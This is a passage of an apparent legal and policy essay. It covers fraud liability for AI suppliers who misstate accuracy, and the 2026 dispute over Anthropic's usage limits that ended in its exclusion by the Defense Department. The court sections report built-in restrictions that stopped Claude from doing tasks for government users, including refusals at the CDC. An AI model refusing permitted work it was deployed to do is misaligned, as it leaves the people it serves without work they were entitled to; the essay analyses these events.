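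Fina and Suzor see a special difficulty for AI, because agencies knowingly accept some errors when they buy it. A numerical threshold resolves much of this difficulty. By setting the threshold at 95%, the benefits agency accepted up to 100 wrong answers in 2,000, but not 180. But if the agency learns of the 91% score and pays the next six invoices without complaint, it weakens any later fraud case about those invoices.

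### Triple damages, penalties and whistleblowers

A company that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In July 2025 the Justice Department raised that penalty to between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). A company that reports its own violation quickly and cooperates may pay double damages instead of triple.

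Agencies can also pursue smaller frauds through an administrative process. A Homeland Security rule in the Federal Register (2025) describes the older version, which allowed a $5,000 penalty for each false claim and up to double the amount claimed. Congress overhauled the process in December 2024 through the Administrative False Claims Act, which covers claims of up to $1 million.

Private whistleblowers start most of the lawsuits. A whistleblower files a complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate. If the Justice Department takes over, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25% to 30%. In fiscal 2025 whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits. Whistleblower cases produced about $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, according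 to Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*. More than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion came from health care.

These suits matter for AI because the best evidence is often inside the supplier. An engineer who watched a manager delete failed test cases has evidence that the agency lacks, and the reward gives the engineer a reason to report it.

The government keeps control of the claim, however. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's case about Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials. The government had declined to join the suit but later stepped in to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. A whistleblower can therefore act when an agency won't, but only if the Justice Department lets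 the case continue.

### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

Companies facing these suits argue that Article II of the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and that Congress can't hand that power to private citizens. Justice Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" for this view, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Supreme Court should consider the issue.

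In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* on this ground. She reasoned that whistleblowers wield so much federal power that they are officers of the United States, whom the President, a court or a department head must appoint. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit reversed her on 1 September 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that whistleblowers don't. It sent back to Mizelle two other arguments, which concern the President's executive power and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

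Every appeals court that has decided whether whistleblower suits are constitutional has upheld them, but challenges continue. Two Fifth Circuit judges have criticised the suits in separate opinions. In March 2026 the Third Circuit heard a challenge from Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company appealing a $1.64 billion judgment. The court then appointed a mediator, and the case was still pending in October. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*, the Eleventh Circuit's September ruling probably delays Supreme Court review because it avoided a split between appeals courts.

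If the challengers eventually win, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases. But it would have to find more of them itself, and a $12 million AI order is unlikely to be a high priority.

### Cybersecurity clauses as a precedent

By late 2026, no public judgment or settlement under the Act appeared to concern a supplier's promise to a federal agency about an AI model's accuracy or safety. Defence cybersecurity is the closest tested precedent, because contractors there also make technical promises that the government can't easily check.

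Since 2015 the defence clause 252.204-7012 has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow the NIST standard SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements cover areas such as access controls and security plans. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information. Since 2020 the Department of Defense has required many contractors to submit a compliance score between −203 and 110. Most have scored themselves.

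The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against companies that allegedly misstated their compliance.

| Company | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million, July 2022 | Misrepresented its cybersecurity to the Defense Department and NASA |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | Reported a score of 104 and was slow to correct it after a consultant found −142 |
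| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Used a development system without the required controls for defence work |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Ran a lab without antivirus software and reported a score of 98 that did not describe the lab's real systems |
| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | Scored itself a perfect 110 before a government audit produced a negative score |
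| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million, September 2026 | Failed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of a defence contract |

A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, since a company may pay just to avoid a trial. Aerojet's case came closest to a verdict, settling on the second day of trial. The company's former head of cybersecurity, who had brought the case, received $2.61 million. Aerojet had argued that it told the government about its shortcomings, but in 2019 a judge let the case proceed because the whistleblower alleged that the company had disclosed only some of them. An AI supplier that admits to "occasional errors" while hiding a failed test could face the same allegation.

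The government could bring these cases even if no cyberattack had succeeded. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees them, said they were about misrepresentations, "not about data breaches." By analogy, the government could sue over a false accuracy report without the benefits agency first having to find a claimant who had lost money.

Two other settlements concern subjects even closer to AI safety terms. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations about cybersecurity in the design of its own products. Mayer Brown calls it the first such settlement with a device manufacturer. In February 2026 Insect Shield and the estate of its co-founder paid $1.4 million over military uniforms treated with insecticide. The government alleged that the company had failed to meet the contract's quality-testing requirement, according to Whistleblower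 Network News' *Military Uniform Manufacturer Pays $1.4M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker on standards. SP 800-171 is public, and two competent auditors should broadly agree on whether a system meets it. An AI supplier can more plausibly claim to have misunderstood a test that an agency wrote for a single order.

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it did not trust self-reported compliance. In the first phase, from 10 November 2025, contractors mostly assessed themselves. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor to win a contract.

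The department suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026. In a memo, the Pentagon told contracting officers to amend open solicitations and remove the requirements from existing contracts, while keeping the underlying security standard. Under another memo on 3 September, they had to remove every requirement for a third-party assessment, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

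For now, the DoD CIO (the department's chief information officer) relies on self-assessments and some government-led ones. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, objected that the industry had already tried self-assessment and it had failed. The organisation stands to benefit from outside assessments, but LOGZONE's scores support its argument. With fewer independent checks, compliance depends more on the threat of fraud liability.

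### Possible liability on the benefits order

The table shows what the same $12 million order could cost a dishonest contractor, assuming 36 equal monthly invoices. The lower figures apply if the false statement hid a 20% loss in the assistant's value, and the higher figures apply if the assistant was worthless to the agency.

| What the contractor did | Payments affected | Triple damages | Penalties | Total |
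|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fall to 91% promptly | None | None | None | Contract remedies only |
| Hid the fall and sent six more invoices | $2 million | $1.2 million to $6 million | $86,000 to $172,000 | $1.3 million to $6.2 million |
| Faked the acceptance test and sent all 36 invoices | $12 million | $7.2 million to $36 million | $515,000 to $1.03 million | $7.7 million to $37 million |
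| Lied to obtain a $1 order | $1 | 60 cents to $3 | $14,308 to $28,619 | About the same as the penalty |

The range is wide because the two sides would dispute what the assistant was worth. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government must show that what it received was worth less than what it paid for. The contractor would have a good argument for the lower figures, because the assistant still answers 91% of questions correctly. The government would reply that an assistant whose answers need constant checking saves caseworkers no time. Most cases settle, often for about twice the loss.

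GSA's 25% cap would not limit any of these amounts, because it covers only decommissioning costs. Penalties also increase with the number of invoices. If the contractor billed separately for each of 10,000 case files, the minimum penalties alone could exceed $143 million, though a court might find that amount unconstitutional. Janssen is making that argument against its own judgment, which includes more than $1.2 billion in penalties, compared with $360 million in triple damages, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions*.

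### Why an agency may not enforce the term

Enforcement can cost the benefits agency more than the breach does. At 91% accuracy, the assistant gives 8,000 more wrong answers a year than it should. If one in 20 of those extra answers leads to an $800 mistake, the agency loses $320,000 a year, or $640,000 over the last two years of the order.

Buying a more expensive replacement for the assistant and moving to it would cost $1.6 million. Retraining 500 caseworkers for two days at $50 an hour would add $400,000, for a total of $2 million. If the agency terminates for convenience and pays the contractor's $200,000 in charges, it spends $2.2 million to avoid a $640,000 loss. If it terminates for cause and wins, it recovers $1.6 million, leaving a net cost of $400,000. On these figures, termination for cause makes financial sense only if the agency has at least about an 87% chance of winning, before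 legal fees.

This calculation leaves out claimants' losses. When a person wrongly loses $800 in benefits, the loss appears in the agency's accounts as a saving unless the person appeals. Also, much of the money the government recovers in fraud cases goes to the Treasury, so the program office may do most of the work and receive little of the money.

The supplier may not care much about losing the order. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, an order worth $4 million a year is 0.02% of sales. A small reseller would care a great deal, but it can't retrain the model, so the threat of losing the order puts the most pressure on the company least able to fix the problem.

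Political priorities also determine which promises the government enforces. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million, without admitting liability, over its certifications that it complied with civil rights requirements. Ward & Berry's *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026) calls this the first settlement from an initiative that the administration had announced a year earlier. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a broader effort to use the Act for the administration's policy and political goals. An administration could similarly pursue AI suppliers over ideological neutrality while ignoring false accuracy scores, and its successor could do the reverse.

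### Deterrence without litigation

The best reply to this pessimism is that fear of a lawsuit may make a supplier behave better even if nobody files one. Its managers don't know which employee might become a whistleblower, and an investigation can cost millions before the supplier pays any settlement or damages. One defence contractor and its private equity owner reported their own cybersecurity violations and got credit for it in a $1.75 million settlement in 2025. After the Pentagon suspended the certification requirement, Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* advised contractors to keep the security improvements they had made, partly because fraud enforcement continues. Such advice can change behaviour at hundreds of companies, and the change wouldn't appear in enforcement statistics.

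Cybersecurity also shows how limited this effect is. The Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, totalling more than $52 million, less than 1% of that year's recoveries under the Act. The defence supply chain includes more than 200,000 companies. LOGZONE's audit took place in 2024, nine years after the security standard entered the defence clause and three years after the Justice Department announced a campaign against cyber fraud.

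Fear of liability can also lead a supplier to refuse to promise a score, or to avoid running tests whose results it would have to disclose. The benefits agency can counter this by requiring the tests in the order and asking a named executive to sign each quarterly result. The signature adds almost no burden, and an executive who has to sign will probably ask to see the data first.

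## When the supplier's own safety limits conflict with the government's demands

AI developers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model. Such a policy can become part of a federal contract and limit how the agency uses the model. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop two of these limits, and the Defense Department excluded the company from its supply chain.

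### How a supplier's licence enters a federal contract

The FAR has long directed agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the seller gives its other customers, if that licence complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Under the standard commercial clause, the licence is an addendum to the contract. A usage policy normally enters the contract with the licence, either as an attachment to the reseller's Schedule contract or as part of its quotation.

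In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears defence contractors' claims, held that a commercial licence can bind the government even if officials neither negotiated it nor saw it before delivery. The terms must match those the vendor customarily gives other buyers and must not violate federal law. CiyaSoft had sold the Army translation software for use in Afghanistan under a contract that did not set out the licence terms, which came with the packaging and appeared on screen during installation.

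A usage policy that applies to every customer fits that rule well. A developer that wants a special restriction for one agency should negotiate it into the contract, because the developer couldn't describe that restriction as customary.

Some common licence terms don't bind the government. An agency can't promise to cover a supplier's losses without limit, because federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. GSA's standard terms for commercial licences also prevent a supplier from materially changing the licence on its own after award. If the supplier thinks the agency has broken the licence, it must file a claim and keep providing the service.

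Suppose the developer's policy forbids customers to let its AI assistant reject benefit claims without human review, and a benefits agency starts doing so. A business customer that broke the same rule could lose its account the next day, but the agency would keep the assistant while the contractor pursued a contract claim that might take years.

The developer may not be able to file that claim itself. Avue Technologies licensed personnel software to the Food and Drug Administration through the reseller Carahsoft, whose Schedule contract included Avue's licence. Avue filed its own claim that the agency had broken the licence, but the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the case because it did not consider the licence a procurement contract.

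In *Avue Technologies v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2024), the Federal Circuit vacated that dismissal because Avue's non-frivolous allegation that it had a contract with the government was enough for the board to hear the case. The court did not decide whether Avue had such a contract. A developer that sells through a reseller should therefore get the reseller's written promise to bring claims on the developer's behalf.

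### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the dispute from emails, sworn statements and government files. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms.

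Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the public product. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model installed on the department's systems.

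The department did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed one of its $200 million frontier AI agreements with the company. But when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, that autumn, the department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

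On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand department policy. His memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. GSA's March draft AI clause used a similar phrase for civilian agencies.

The word "lawful" leaves the department a lot of discretion. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The department's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

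### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs for its defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

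Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, GSA, the Treasury and several other agencies cut off access.

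On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

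### Two exclusion statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement, while 10 U.S.C. 3252 is a narrower defence statute. The table compares both laws with termination for convenience, the ordinary way to end a contract without proving fault.

| | Termination for convenience | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
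|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | One contract or order | Purchases from the supplier, directly or through subcontractors, for national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Required finding | None about risk | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
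| Supplier's chance to respond first | None | The statute doesn't require one | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where Anthropic or another supplier can sue | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims | Federal district court, in Anthropic's case | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 also defines risk differently, as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The second definition is easier to apply to an American company that has openly trained its product to refuse some requests.

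Neither statute supports everything Hegseth announced on 27 February. In court, the Justice Department retreated from his ban on all commercial activity. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the department said the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a tool for writing software for a national security system.

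The civilian benefits agency can't use section 3252, but the head of any executive agency can use section 4713. The agency would have to show a national security risk, so a dispute over how its assistant may handle claims should not qualify.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California against the section 3252 designation and the directives, and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, against the section 4713 designation. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in the California case on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order, in which the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against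 judicial management of military AI purchases during an active conflict.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and broke section 3252.

Her reasoning depended heavily on how little evidence the government had produced. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and cited a lack of trust instead. The files did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

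Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. She did not hold that it had to buy Claude or honour Anthropic's limits in a new contract, and she rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

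### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by section 4713. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things.
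- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.
- A recent dispute over whether the contractual bans covered an ongoing overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He concluded that the department satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. He rejected the speech claim because he found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

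Judge Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao, by contrast, called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also raised a question about the overseas operation with a software vendor, and Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection. In Lin's view, neither event suggests sabotage. But the D.C. Circuit applied a definition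 that does not require an adversary, and it had made clear in April that it would not lightly override the department's judgment on national security.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is the weakest part of its decision. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers nearly the whole industry, and suppliers' main remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority could reply that it also relied on actual refusals and a dispute over Claude's permitted use.

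### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. At the end of May, almost three months after the exclusion took effect, the company was still waiting for the department to decide on reconsideration.

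Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November, and no settlement had become public by early December.

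For now, the section 4713 exclusion stands even though Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation. Anthropic still has other federal customers. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using the company's Mythos model in the spring. GSA's November buying guide listed a discount for agencies on Anthropic's models.

### Who should decide on military uses

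The department's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. According to Michael's sworn declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military could plan an operation around such a call. If each supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, the department would also have to track which models it could use for which tasks.

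Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows its model's failures better than the customer does, and that a manufacturer may ordinarily decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks unsafe. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggested. Elected officials can decide that the military will use autonomous weapons without requiring any particular company to supply them. The department can refuse a product with limits it doesn't want, and Anthropic can refuse to sell one without those limits. Either refusal would ordinarily end the contract. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department instead invoked a rarely used statute.

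The department has a reason to do more than end its own agreement with Anthropic. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so Anthropic's limits could still affect the department through a subcontract. That justifies some control over what goes into the department's systems, but not a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin's account of the February meeting suggests that the fight was mostly over who had the final say. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Even a government that shares a supplier's concerns can change its mind during a contract, so the supplier might want the limit in writing, while the department might prefer to leave it out.

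### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after the department broke with Anthropic. The wording it published allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

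xAI agreed to all lawful uses without announcing any exceptions. Google's agreement, according to press reports in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

| Company | Position on lawful uses | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing it |
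|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused to allow all of them | Flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare | None on Claude Gov beyond the contract |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Human control where law or policy already requires it | Cloud hosting, safety filters and cleared staff |
| Google | Accepted, as reported | Statement of intended use | No veto over lawful operations |
| xAI | Accepted | None announced | None announced |

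OpenAI's limit follows existing rules, so it could weaken if the department changed its policy. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, but outsiders have seen only extracts and can't check how well that would work. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was writing about a competitor that had just signed with the department after the department broke with his own company, Anthropic. OpenAI may in practice be better able to stop a forbidden use than Anthropic was, because its filters sit between the user and the model.

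### Whether a supplier can enforce a use limit

A use limit in a signed contract binds the government, and *CiyaSoft* suggests that a customary limit in a licence does too. But these limits are hard to enforce, because the supplier has to find out about a violation first. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and insiders are less likely to leak or complain when the work is classified.

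When a supplier brings a contract claim over a breach of its safety limits, boards of contract appeals and the Court of Federal Claims mostly award money and do not order the agency to stop. If the supplier argues instead that use outside the licence infringed its copyright, federal law again limits it to damages. A developer whose model the military used to monitor Americans would struggle to show a financial loss. The people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, but they are not parties to the contract.

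Technical controls are more effective because the supplier does not have to go to court to enforce them. But the D.C. Circuit treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk that justified excluding it. Under that decision, a supplier's ability to enforce its limits strengthens the department's argument for exclusion. The safest course is for the supplier to describe every filter and refusal in the contract and get the department's agreement before delivery, because the department would then find it hard to claim that it did not expect them.

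A supplier has the most leverage before it signs a contract. An agency may accept limits to get a model that is much better than its rivals, and the difficulty of switching gives the supplier some leverage afterward. For example, the announcement in which Hegseth ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's services also required the company to keep providing them for up to six months. A supplier's leverage shrinks as competing models improve. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

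The government has greater leverage because exclusion can cost a supplier far more than the contract in dispute. The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the company presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor could follow that advice to protect its own defence contracts, even if it doesn't believe Claude is dangerous.

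### The effect on contractors' speech

Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the court's broad reading of the Act could make companies more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

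Katsas answered that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term. On that view, a contractor may freely criticise the department's AI policy as long as it accepts the terms the department considers essential. Government buyers routinely reject companies over contract terms, and a company should not gain protection from such rejection simply by publishing its objections.

The department's own documents make that answer harder to accept. Michael's memorandum included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had increased the risk, and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". These statements raise the question of whether the department would have excluded a company that refused the same term in private. Lin concluded that the department had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic,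 while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the refusal was enough.

Even if the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, a cautious company will notice that public criticism appeared in the official case for exclusion. It may negotiate quietly or drop a safety limit without telling anyone. Outsiders know what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to or refused largely because this dispute became public. If the next dispute stays private, Congress and the public may never learn that a supplier considered a use unsafe.
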